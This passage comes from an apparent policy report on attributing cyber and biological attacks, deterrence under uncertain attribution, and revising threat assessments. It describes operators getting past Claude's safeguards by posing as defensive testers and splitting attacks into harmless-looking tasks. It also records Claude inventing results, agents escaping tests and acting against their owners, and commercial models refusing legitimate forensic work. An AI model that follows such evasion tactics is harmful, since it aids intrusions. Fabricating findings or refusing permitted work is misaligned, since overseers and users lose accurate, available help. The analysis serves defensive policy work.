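AI can also help investigators. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the work because the logs were full of attack commands, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model. Investigators need to check the results, because *LCC-LLM* (2026) warns that language models can invent threats and technical clues when analysing malicious software.

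### Evidence about outbreaks

After a biological incident, genomic evidence helps to identify the laboratory the pathogen came from. Scientists sequence the pathogen and compare it with known strains, since a close match suggests a common origin. Epidemiological evidence about who fell ill, where and when helps to locate the release, as it did at Sverdlovsk. Neither kind of evidence usually identifies a person, so investigators also need access records, purchases, messages or witnesses.

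The American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, show that finding the source of a weapon may not establish who is responsible for the attack. Scientists soon identified the strain, but many laboratories held it. The FBI later used rare genetic variants in the spores to connect them to a flask at an army research institute in Maryland. More than a hundred people had had access to the flask. The FBI concluded that one of the institute's scientists, Bruce Ivins, had sent the letters, but he died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Although the FBI attributed the spores to a government laboratory, it did not conclude that any government had ordered the attack.

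AI could make a genetic match weaker evidence that a pathogen came from a particular laboratory. If AI systems help more people construct pathogens from published genetic sequences, someone could match a laboratory's strain without obtaining a sample. There is no well-known case of this, but investigators should guard against it. The pattern of illness is much harder to forge because it depends on where thousands of people happened to be. A team that suspects a planted genetic clue should therefore check whether the earliest cases point to the same source.

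### A worked example

Officials can combine uncertain clues by assigning each suspect a probability and revising it as evidence arrives. In an invented example, a team investigating a cyberattack uses past behaviour and current tensions to set starting probabilities, called priors, of 0.50 for State A, 0.15 for State B, 0.25 for criminals and 0.10 for an uncontrolled agent.

Investigators then find a hacking tool linked to State A. The team estimates the probability of finding it under each explanation: 0.6 if A was responsible, 0.3 if B was, and 0.2 if criminals or an agent were. It multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The probability that State A was responsible is now 0.30 divided by 0.415, or about 0.72.

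If the tool is instead public, like ARTEX, State A is as likely to use it as before, but everyone else is much more likely to, so the other three likelihoods rise to 0.5. The same clue then raises the probability for State A only to about 0.55.

| Suspect | Prior | Likelihood, tool linked to A | Revised probability | Likelihood, public tool | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.5 for others, 0.6 for A | 0.55 |
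| State B | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Criminals | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Uncontrolled agent | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Whether a probability of 0.72 is high enough to justify retaliation depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose the government gains 10 if it retaliates against the guilty party, loses 20 if it retaliates against an innocent one, and gets zero if it does nothing. If *p* is the probability that State A is guilty, retaliation has a positive expected value when 10*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above two thirds. The expected result is a gain of about 1.7 at 0.72 and a loss of about 3.6 at 0.55, so the government should retaliate in the first case and hold back in the second, even though investigators found the same tool in both.

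The calculation also shows that the decision to retaliate depends partly on an opinion officials held before the attack. If the team had started with 0.40 for State A and divided the rest among the others in the same proportions, the tool linked to A would have raised A's probability to only 0.63, below the cutoff. No-regret measures do not have to meet this cutoff, because they do not involve accusing anyone.

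### Deterrence with several suspects

The example treats the attack as over, but how a government responds to doubtful evidence also influences who attacks it next. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study this with a formal model of one defender and several potential attackers.

1. At most one potential attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. Only that attacker knows how much it would gain.
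2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for all the evidence about whether an attack occurred and who was behind it. The signal is noisy, so an attack by State A may produce evidence against State B or no evidence at all.
3. The defender works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty. This depends on the signal and on how often the defender expects each suspect to attack.
4. The defender retaliates against any suspect whose probability of guilt exceeds a cutoff. Retaliation brings a benefit *y*, but hitting an innocent party also costs 1, so it pays when the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. The two-thirds cutoff in the worked example is this rule with *y* equal to one third.
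5. Potential attackers anticipate all this. Each attacks only if its gain is larger than the added risk of retaliation that the attack would bring.

The defender can make three errors, and Baliga and colleagues give real cases of each.

- A false alarm occurs when the defender perceives an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a simulation by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired.
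- A detection failure occurs when the defender misses a real attack. For more than a year, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site while Iranian officials suspected faulty parts, poor engineering or sabotage by insiders.
- Misidentification occurs when the defender blames the wrong attacker. Early reports attributed the 2016 theft of the same committee's files to a lone Romanian hacker, whom Russian security agencies were in fact impersonating.

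The model's main result is that one attacker's aggression emboldens the others. In the worked example, suppose investigators find a strong clue against State B, with a likelihood of 0.9 if B is guilty and 0.05 under each of the other explanations. With the original priors, B's probability of guilt is about 0.76, so B can expect punishment. If State A then starts attacking three times as often, the same clue puts B's probability of guilt at only about 0.59. B is now less likely to be punished for the same attacks, so it may attack more. Baliga said in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) that if Russia seems aggressive enough, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

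This does not lead to an endless spiral, because suspicion is relative. The attacker that increases its attacks by the largest proportion becomes the most suspect and faces more retaliation, which restrains it. But a government that watches only its main rival gives the others a reason to attack.

### Why better attribution can weaken deterrence

In the model, a government that gets better at identifying attackers often deters more attacks. Fewer false alarms always help, and so does detecting more attacks if the government can correctly identify the newly detected attackers. But two other kinds of improvement can weaken deterrence.

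An example from Baliga and colleagues concerns the pursuit of certainty. The United States faces a single potential attacker, North Korea, and retaliates only if it is at least 50 percent sure of an attack. At first, its only evidence is suspicious traffic from North Korean servers, which appears in three quarters of attacks and in a quarter of the periods without one. North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. When the United States sees the traffic, it is therefore exactly 50 percent sure of an attack, and it retaliates two times in three.

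American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. It proves guilt, and they can find it in a quarter of attacks. But when they see suspicious traffic without the snippet, they now reason that a real attack might well have contained it, so their confidence in North Korea's guilt falls from 50 to 40 percent. They stop retaliating in those cases, which encourages North Korea to attack. In the model's equilibrium, North Korea takes a third of its opportunities to attack instead of a quarter, and the United States retaliates only one time in three when it sees suspicious traffic without the snippet.

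Deterrence can also suffer if a government detects more attacks but cannot tell who carried them out. In a second example, Iran gets better at detecting Israeli attacks, but many of the newly detected ones look as if they came from Saudi Arabia. Iran can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating against that country. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which casts doubt on the evidence against Israel too. Eventually Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity. The AI-enabled equivalent would be a monitoring system that detects many more intrusions, most of them by software that anyone can download.

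Both results assume that potential attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. If the defender improves the evidence secretly, the improvement can only help. Even when deterrence weakens, the defender gains from punishing fewer innocent parties, so the overall effect can go either way.

### Clear and ambiguous signals

According to the model, a government that can commit itself in advance should promise to retaliate more readily after clear signals than it otherwise would. After ambiguous signals it may do better to retaliate less, because the firm policy deters real attacks and a larger share of the ambiguous signals are then false alarms. In a third example, a defender without a prior commitment retaliates half the time after either an intermediate or a highly informative signal. With a commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after the highly informative signal and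 never after the intermediate one, and attacks become less frequent.

Baliga and colleagues reject proposals to hold a government responsible for every attack that comes from its territory. They also advise against concentrating threats on the most aggressive rival, because extra threats work best against countries whose attacks are easy to identify or that are undecided enough about attacking for a threat to deter them.

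Governments should be careful about turning this into doctrine. The model ends when the defender retaliates, so the other side never strikes back. Partly for that reason, it implies that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always improves deterrence, a conclusion that would be reckless if retaliation could start a war. The researchers acknowledge that in a model where everyone can both attack and retaliate, a mistaken response might spread the conflict, or might halt it if the innocent victim could not tell who had hit it. Using a related model, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) found that announcing a capacity to retaliate can deter an attacker but can also lure it into attacking more.

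### Uncontrolled agents and their operators

In the model, every potential attacker weighs its gains against the risk of punishment, but an uncontrolled agent may not. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports case studies in which AI agents damaged their owners' interests, and concludes that agents "do not reliably behave as if they are accountable" to their owners. An agent trying to finish a test is even less likely to respond to a foreign government's threats.

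Uncontrolled agents still weaken deterrence between states, because they add suspects. Suppose the prior for an uncontrolled agent in the worked example rises from 0.10 to 0.30 after a series of escapes, and the other priors shrink in proportion. The tool linked to State A now raises A's probability of guilt to only about 0.64, below the cutoff. Every publicised escape therefore makes it a little safer for a state to attack. It also makes it easier for a guilty government to claim that one of its agents acted without orders. Investigators could check that claim against the agent's instructions and logs, but the accused government may be the only one that has them.

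The people who run AI agents can respond to penalties, even if the agents cannot. A company that expects penalties for its agents' intrusions has a reason to isolate its tests properly. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that a user who delegates a task to an agent remains responsible for its foreseeable actions. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compared the case with the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988.

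But a penalty for the intrusion alone could make attribution harder. The Hugging Face case was solved only because OpenAI and its victim compared what they knew, and a developer that fears prosecution may keep quiet. A government can reduce this risk by punishing concealment more heavily than the original mistake. It should also penalize the operator. Retaliating against the state where a company has its headquarters would punish a government that may have known nothing, and would do little to make the company more careful.

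### False flags

In a false-flag operation, an attacker makes its work look like somebody else's. The best-documented cyber case is Olympic Destroyer, malicious software that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found a fingerprint of the tools used to build the software. According to Security Affairs, the fingerprint was a "100% match" with software from Lazarus, a North Korean group, and matched no other file Kaspersky knew.

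The researchers provisionally blamed Lazarus. But at one of the affected sites in South Korea, IT-Online reported, they found a motive and some methods that did not fit Lazarus. They therefore checked the fingerprint by hand and found that it did not match the code around it. Kaspersky concluded on its research site, Securelist, that the malware's creators had deliberately copied the fingerprint from an earlier Lazarus program. The perfect match had persuaded analysts because they thought nobody would bother to forge that part of a file.

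SecurityWeek reported that Kaspersky had also found signs of a Russian group, while another company, Intezer, had found links to China. American officials told the press later that month that Russian military intelligence was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records that Britain publicly accused Russia on 19 October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) noted that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led to sanctions or war.

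The model of Baliga and colleagues predicts that an attacker will prefer to pose as a country that already attacks often, because the defender will readily blame that country. It also predicts that the attacker will prefer a country whose attacks are usually easy to identify, because the defender has good reason to trust evidence pointing to such a country, which makes a forgery more convincing. A team should therefore be especially suspicious of evidence that perfectly matches a well-known group. It should look for a second clue that the attacker could not have copied from a published report, such as an intercepted order or a payment.

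### Blaming the usual suspect

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the Pentagon discovered that intruders were taking data from its computers. The traffic came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first attributed the attacks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in California and Israel. The operation to catch them was called Solar Sunrise.

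The route of the traffic was weak evidence, because teenagers and Iraqi agents could both have used it. Investigators were persuaded mainly by the crisis with Iraq. Past behaviour belongs in the calculation, as the priors in the worked example show, but relying on it can compound mistakes. If officials wrongly blame State A for an attack, that attack enters A's record and raises its prior next time. To guard against this, a team should write down its priors before it sees the new evidence, leave doubtful cases out of a suspect's record, and repeat the calculation with a lower prior for the leading suspect. If lowering State A's prior from 0.50 to 0.40 puts it below the cutoff, ministers should know that before they retaliate.

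A state can also be too cautious. Baliga and colleagues suggest that the United States has hesitated to retaliate for attacks traced to China partly because other attackers have a reason to work through Chinese computers. The same uncertainty helps China deny attacks it did carry out.

### Announcing too much confidence

Officials can overstate their confidence without lying, commonly by counting the same clue twice. Suppose two agencies report the tool linked to State A, and the team treats their reports as independent. It will apply the likelihoods twice, raising the probability that A is responsible from 0.72 to about 0.87. If both agencies relied on the same file, the second report adds no evidence. A growing number of reports with no new underlying evidence is a warning sign, so the team should trace each report back to the original observation.

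AI-written analysis can make it harder to judge who is responsible. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models attribute attacks inconsistently and with too much confidence. If several agencies give the same evidence to similar models, the agencies may agree only because the models made the same error.

People can also become overconfident in a claim as it is retold, as happened in the Medicare case. "The server belongs to a group that we associate with State A" can become "State A attacked us", which merges the three questions into one. Once a head of government has publicly accused another state, withdrawing the accusation is embarrassing, and officials have less reason to look for evidence against it. A public statement should therefore address the machine, the people and the government separately, and state the confidence in each answer.

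Companies have sometimes withheld judgment under pressure. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* appeared on 14 February 2018, when others were already naming culprits. It reported many leads but "no conclusive attribution", and suggested that the contradictory similarities in the code might be a sign of a false flag. It also advised readers to treat the malware as a serious danger, which they could do without knowing who wrote it.

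## Revising the threat assessment after one incident

Ministers will want to know what to expect after an attack, whoever carried it out. A threat assessment is a government's estimate of who might attack, how, when and with what effect. A single incident can change it sharply because serious cyber and biological attacks are rare, so officials have few earlier cases to compare with the new one.

### Four beliefs that an incident can change

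An incident can change what officials believe about attackers' abilities and intentions, the timing of the next attack, and AI's contribution, but each of these beliefs needs its own evidence.

To learn how much ability a successful attack took, investigators reconstruct the obstacles the attacker overcame. An intruder who guessed a weak password has shown very little ability, but one who found an unknown flaw in well-maintained software has shown that similar systems elsewhere are at risk. After a biological attack, investigators can judge the attacker's ability from the quality of the material and the equipment needed to make it.

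Officials can infer an attacker's intentions from the choice of target, any demands, intercepted messages and what the attacker chose not to do. If an intruder reached a power station's controls and left them alone, the aim was more likely espionage or preparation for a later attack than immediate sabotage. These inferences also depend on attribution. Officials can learn little about a particular government's plans from an attack by an unknown party, and nothing from a break-in by an AI agent that no one controlled.

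How soon another attack may come depends on whether the attacker still has access, material and people, and on whether anyone else could copy the method. The severity of the first attack is an unreliable guide, because the attacker may have used up their only opportunity on a devastating attack or carried out a trivial one as a rehearsal. Assessors may still rely on severity, especially if they fear another attack. That fear made participants in RAND's exercises more aggressive.

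What the AI system contributed affects how many people could carry out a similar attack. If it supplied a step the attackers could not have completed themselves, others who lack the same skill may now be dangerous too. If it only saved a competent group time, that group can attack more often, but the number of capable groups has hardly changed. The best evidence is the developer's record of what the attackers asked for and received, compared with what similar people achieve without AI.

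In a hypothetical example, criminals enter a water company's network through a flaw that the software's maker fixed a year ago. They cut off the water supply, demand a ransom, and use a chatbot to translate their note. The incident shows almost nothing new about ability, and AI made no difference to the outcome. But it shows that these criminals are willing to interrupt a water supply, and that they could within days attack other companies that have not fixed the flaw. A minister who hears that "AI-enabled hackers" have cut off the water may revise all four beliefs upwards, although the evidence supports revising only two.

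### How far one event should move the estimate

Statisticians often estimate the frequency of rare events by treating an earlier judgement as if it were a record of past events. In another constructed example, a team's earlier judgement is equivalent to a record of one major attack in 50 years, or 2 percent a year. An attack happens the next year, so the team adds one event and one year to the record, making two attacks in 51 years. The estimate rises to about 3.9 percent a year, or one attack in about 25 years.

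Another team also starts at 2 percent a year, but its prior is equivalent to ten attacks in 500 years, perhaps because it has pooled 50 years of records from ten similar countries. After the same attack, this team counts 11 events in 501 years, or one in about 46 years. The incident nearly doubles the first team's estimate but raises the second's by only about a tenth, although both teams would have given ministers the same figure the day before.

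| Evidence | Prior worth 1 event in 50 years | Prior worth 10 events in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2.0% a year (one in 50 years) | 2.0% a year (one in 50 years) |
| One attack in the next year | 3.9% (one in 25) | 2.2% (one in 46) |
| One attack, then ten years without any | 3.3% (one in 30) | 2.2% (one in 46) |
| One campaign mistakenly counted as ten attacks | 21.6% (one in 5) | 4.0% (one in 25) |

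Choosing between the priors means deciding how many past years still resemble the present. An official who argues that AI has made the old records irrelevant is in effect arguing for the weaker prior. She may be right, but her estimate will then rise sharply after every incident, including any that later turns out to be a false alarm, and it should fall faster than her colleagues' estimates when nothing happens. Two advisers who disagree after an attack may therefore agree completely about the attack itself but disagree about how relevant past years are. Ministers can find this out by asking each adviser how many years of evidence the earlier estimate was worth.

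### When one attack makes another more likely

The calculation assumes that attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, which may not hold when an attacker has a reusable exploit (code or a technique that takes advantage of a particular flaw). Suppose an attacker uses one against a hospital, and 300 other hospitals run the same software. An estimate of 3.9 percent a year puts the chance of another attack in the next month at about 0.3 percent. But the attacker can hit any of the 300 tomorrow, and the true risk depends on how fast the hospitals repair the flaw. Once all of them have repaired it, the risk may be lower than it was before the incident, because the attacker has lost a method that defenders did not know about.

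Reuse also causes counting errors. If one group hits ten hospitals in a week with the same method, the attacks are closer to a single event than to ten. A team that records them as ten independent events will raise its long-run estimate too far, to one attack every five years. The team should therefore give ministers one estimate of the danger from this attacker and its imitators over the coming weeks, and another of how often new attacks will occur over the coming years.

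A reusable biological design is worse than a reusable software exploit, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Someone who has made a working pathogen can make or release more of it, and anyone who obtains the design may be able to do the same. The danger lasts until investigators find the people and the material, or until doctors have a vaccine or treatment. If the attacker depended on an open-weight model, anyone with a copy can still get the same help.

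### A spying campaign run largely by AI

The best-documented attempt to measure AI's contribution to a real cyber operation concerns a group that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

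The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms carrying out defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Almost all the tools were standard and open-source.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, partly because the pace reached several operations a second, far too fast for a person typing instructions. But people approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. In one illustration, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for only two to ten minutes, but the operator made the decision to attack.

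Outside security researchers disputed how autonomous the campaign had been. Anthropic had not published the technical traces they needed to check its estimate, and some doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of the model than ordinary users did. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic regards these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

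Even if nobody disputed that AI did 90 percent of the work, that figure would not measure uplift, because a well-resourced state group could have hired people to do the same work. The campaign mainly shows that AI let the group pursue more targets at once with fewer staff. Anthropic also suggests that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. That is plausible given how ordinary the tools were, but professionals ran this campaign, so it cannot establish what less experienced groups would achieve.

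Officials should also decide how much to revise their assessment based on what they expected before the case. Anthropic had already measured AI cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and says it was surprised mainly by how quickly they appeared in real attacks at scale. An analyst who had accepted that trend had less to revise than one who thought such operations were years away.

GTG-1002 is no longer an isolated case. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists a September 2026 report by Anthropic under 37 labels of the same type. Attacks may not have grown as fast as the number of labels, because Anthropic expanded its detection systems after the 2025 campaign. A team that treats every newly detected case as a new kind of event will mistake better monitoring for a worsening threat.

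### What AI did for laboratory novices

For biology, a randomised trial offers better evidence about uplift than any single incident could. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless.

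The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The difference of one person is far too small to show that AI hindered people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

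The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

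The trial was too small for its purpose because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the observed rates, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because models and users have since improved and an attacker might have better tools. But participants received a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would have been harder.

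The result should lower an official's estimate of how much a mid-2025 chatbot helped an average novice. It is much weaker evidence about a trained biologist, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. It also can't settle whether AI helped a particular attacker, since an average across 77 students is compatible with decisive help for one person. Participants in RAND's Viral Uplift exercises disagreed about AI's role in a biological threat. After a real outbreak, only records of what the attacker had asked and done could resolve such a disagreement.

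### Forecasts of an AI-related epidemic

No AI-enabled epidemic is known to have happened, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biologists and biosecurity experts estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

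Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied the risk was already five times their baseline. The experts also thought safeguards could offset much of the danger. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4 percent if models were also better protected against misuse and screening of DNA orders were compulsory.

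In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, which is a reasonable response to a small trial of models that were already ageing.

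GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* calculates the risk from a lone terrorist with a simple model built on historical cases and expert judgement. The results depend heavily on the inputs. This version of the report gives 0.1 and 0.6 percent, while another gives 0.15 and 1.0 percent.

| Source | Event | Baseline for one year | Assumed change | Risk after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
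| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | AI matches a top team of virologists in a test | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | A new trial finds that AI raises novices' success from 5% to 25% | 0.7% |
| GovAI | Epidemic caused by a lone terrorist | 0.1% | AI enables a further 10% of science undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and does well in a study of attack planning | 0.6% |

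The experts behind these medians disagreed widely. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. A minister who receives only the median may think the experts broadly agree. Also, nobody can check these forecasts against a record of similar events. Small percentages still matter because the harm would be so large. GovAI's increase is equivalent to roughly 10,000 expected deaths a year.

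The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer forecasts that cover AI harm more broadly, from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, and less often expected deliberate use of AI as a weapon. These figures cannot replace the epidemic estimates, because an event with 50 deaths is far more likely than an epidemic with 100,000.

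### The anthrax letters of 2001

The American anthrax letters show how a small biological attack can change policy before investigators know who was responsible. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the letters infected at least 22 people and killed five. About 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution, and spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms.

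In the 2001 anthrax attacks, the next attack came sooner than any historical average would have suggested. The first letters went to media organisations in September. On 4 October officials announced that a newspaper employee in Florida had anthrax, and between 6 and 9 October two more letters entered the post, addressed to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The sender still had spores and a working method, much like an intruder exploiting a vulnerability that has not been patched.

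Officials also underestimated how dangerous the powder was. Senate staff opened the Daschle letter on 15 October, but the Brentwood sorting centre in Washington stayed open until 21 October. One of its workers died that day and another died the next. Health officials had assumed that a sealed envelope would not leak enough spores to endanger the people sorting it. They knew by then that someone intended to kill, but they had not revised their belief about the danger the letters posed in the mail.

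Suspicion soon turned to foreign enemies. The notes in the envelopes bore the date of the 11 September attacks and praised Allah, which pointed to Islamist terrorists. In late October ABC News reported that tests had found bentonite, an additive associated with Iraq's weapons programme. Time's *Was There an Anthrax Push into War With Iraq?*, an interview with the journalist David Willman, recounts his finding that no test had detected any. The false report made the attack look more sophisticated than the evidence justified, which suggested that a state was responsible.

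The anthrax letters had some well-documented influence on the argument over Iraq. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told Willman that he had assumed Iraq was behind them. Tom Ridge, who led homeland security, recalled that some people in the White House were "absolutely certain" of it. When Colin Powell, the secretary of state, argued the case against Iraq at the United Nations in February 2003, he held up a vial and reminded his audience what a teaspoon of anthrax had done in Washington. Christopher Meyer, then the British ambassador, later testified that the letters "really spooked people" and that American policy hardened after them (Los Angeles Times, *Blair words on Iraq changed after 2002 visit with Bush, Briton testifies*).

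The claim that the United States would have stayed out of Iraq without the letters is conjecture. Wolfowitz and Donald Rumsfeld had called for Saddam Hussein's removal in 1998. According to Shoup (2009), in *Reporter's Podcast*, Meyer also testified that on 11 September itself Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had mentioned looking for a link to Saddam. Historians still disagree about the main motive for the war, with some emphasising fear of further attacks and others a desire for American primacy (Stieb, 2023). The letters probably contributed to the decision if fear was the main motive, but if it was primacy, they may have served mostly as an argument for a war that leaders already wanted.

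The plan for smallpox vaccination went even further beyond the evidence. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that about half a million military personnel would be vaccinated and that a similar number of health workers would be offered the vaccine, though he said he knew of no imminent attack. The letters were evidence that someone was willing to use a biological weapon, but not that anyone possessed smallpox, which spreads easily between people, unlike anthrax. By the end of 2003 only about 40,000 civilian workers had accepted the vaccine, after reports of heart inflammation and with no sign of an attack. Wider fears after 11 September and suspicions about Iraq also contributed to the plan, so nobody can say how much of it was due to the letters.

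The effect on spending is easier to see. Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* puts civilian biodefence funding in the following years at $41 billion, though here too the letters' share cannot be separated from the effect of 11 September. Whether the spending was excessive depends on what it bought. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that less than 2 percent of federal spending on biological weapons from 2001 to 2008 went to preventing their development and use. But an analysis cited by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found that only a tenth of the $6.4 billion proposed for 2012 was solely for civilian biodefence, and the rest also served purposes such as public health.

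The FBI did not connect the spores to Bruce Ivins's flask until 2007, four years after the invasion of Iraq, and the U.S. Department of Justice closed the case against him in 2010. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) considered the genetic link inconclusive, partly because some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently. The council was not asked to judge Ivins's guilt, and the FBI had also relied on ordinary detective work.

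The National Research Council's findings about the maker's ability matter just as much for a threat assessment. The council found no evidence that anyone had added a substance to make the spores disperse better, and no scientific basis for estimating the skill needed to prepare them. The work might have taken a few days or several months. So even ten years later, it was impossible to tell from the powder alone whether making it required the resources of a state.

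### Recognising overreaction and underreaction

Overreaction often begins when people treat evidence for one belief as evidence for others. After the anthrax letters, proof that an unknown person could send spores through the post became part of the case that Iraq intended to attack. The same mistake can harm individuals. The FBI investigated Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the army institute, partly because he seemed to have the necessary knowledge and access. Investigators later established that he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask, and the government settled with him for $5.82 million.

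Underreaction is harder to notice because it usually looks like caution. Officials may leave an estimate unchanged until attribution is complete, even though a reusable exploit is dangerous no matter who has it. They may cite an inconclusive trial as proof that AI gives no help, or dismiss an AI-enabled attack because each technique in it was familiar. GTG-1002's techniques were also familiar, but it used them against about 30 organisations with little human labour.

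A team can guard against both errors by recording its estimate for each belief before and after the incident, the evidence that changed it, and a date for reviewing it. American biodefence shows why the review date matters. Willman argues that the expansion after 2001 gave thousands more researchers access to dangerous pathogens, which gave more insiders the opportunity to steal one. By the time the FBI blamed an insider for the letters, well over 200 university and private laboratories were doing such research, and biodefence leaders had successfully opposed proposals for much tighter controls on who could handle the pathogens.

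## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Once a government has revised its threat assessment, it has to decide how serious the incident is. Officials often argue about this without realizing that they mean different thresholds. A minister who says that an attack on hospitals has "crossed the line" may mean that the health service can no longer cope, that international law now permits a military response, or that the attacker has done something her government had promised to punish. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

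The operational threshold separates an incident that the usual agencies can handle from a national crisis, in which the head of government takes charge. It depends on the damage and the capacity to cope, so officials can apply it without knowing who was responsible. The legal threshold determines which responses international law allows, and usually depends on both the harm and whether a state was responsible. A government sets the political threshold by saying what it would respond to and how.

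An incident can cross one threshold without crossing the others. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Governments faced an emergency, but nobody had attacked them. A spy inside a network that carries nuclear orders may alarm a government more than a week of cancelled flights would, even without disrupting anything or using force. Officials who confuse the thresholds may retaliate without a lawful basis because the damage is severe, or delay emergency measures while lawyers decide how to classify the attack.

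### When an incident becomes a national crisis

RAND Europe ran three table-top exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France to test how officials recognise a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 officials played members of a Cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a rival developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but this was of little use once criminals could switch to the rival model.

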